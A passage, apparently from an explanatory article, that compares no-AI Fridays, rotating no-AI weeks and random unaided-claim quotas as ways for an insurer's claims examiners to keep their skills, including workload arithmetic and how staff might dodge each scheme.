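| Who gets the practice | Everyone who works on Fridays | Everyone, if managers keep to the schedule | Everyone, in proportion to their caseload |
| Hard claims | Only those that can't wait until Monday | Most that arrive that week | The same share as in the whole caseload |
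| Easiest way to evade it | Postponing difficult claims | Postponing the week | Asking another AI tool |
| Work left over | 200 claims every Friday | About 18 claims a day | About 13 claims a day |

A fixed no-AI day, such as every Friday, misses part-time staff who never work that day. A rotation can include them, but only if managers don't move turns whenever the office is busy. Managers may be especially reluctant to spare their fastest examiner, who could then go a year without practice. Software that randomly selects claims to be reviewed without AI gives every examiner some practice, and nobody has to schedule it.

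A fixed no-AI day lets examiners put off hard claims. An examiner who opens a confusing file on Friday afternoon can leave it for Monday, when the model is available again. She can't put off most of her work for a whole week, so a week-long rotation should give her a more realistic mix of claims, but it could still miss rare cases. If one claim in 50 is fraudulent, a week of 150 claims will contain about three frauds on average, and some weeks will contain none. The quota spreads its nine or so frauds over the year. Because it selects claims at random, the insurer can also fairly compare her accuracy with and without the model.

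How easily an examiner can evade a ban on AI depends partly on what the insurer can switch off. On an AI-free day or week, it can disable all its AI tools for the people concerned. Under a quota, the examiner needs those tools for her other claims, so she could paste the driver's statement into the company chatbot and ask for an assessment. To prevent this, the software would have to block every AI tool while an unaided claim is open. None of the three schedules stops her from using a chatbot on her own phone.

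Each unaided claim takes four extra minutes on any of these schedules, so the total delay depends on how many claims the insurer sets aside to be handled without AI, and the schedule determines when the delay occurs. After an AI-free Friday, each examiner would need to handle two or three extra claims a day from Monday to Thursday to catch up. Examiners may do that by relying more heavily on the model, which would undo some of the benefit. Taking AI-free weeks in turns spreads the delay over the year, but if all 20 examiners took the same week, they would end it 1,000 claims behind. With a quota, each examiner loses eight minutes a day.

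A day when the whole office works without AI has one advantage over the other two schedules: it shows what would happen in an outage. Under a quota or a staggered rotation, an examiner who gets stuck can still turn to colleagues who have the model, and the insurer never finds out how quickly the queue grows when nobody has it. One or two days a year would be enough for this, rather than every Friday, preferably unannounced so that nobody can save the difficult claims for the next morning.

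In software, a shared no-AI day may also be the most practical choice. A developer can spend a week on one feature, so there are no separate cases for a computer to pick at random. Hiding the AI's help on one file is also of little use if the AI has already written the rest.
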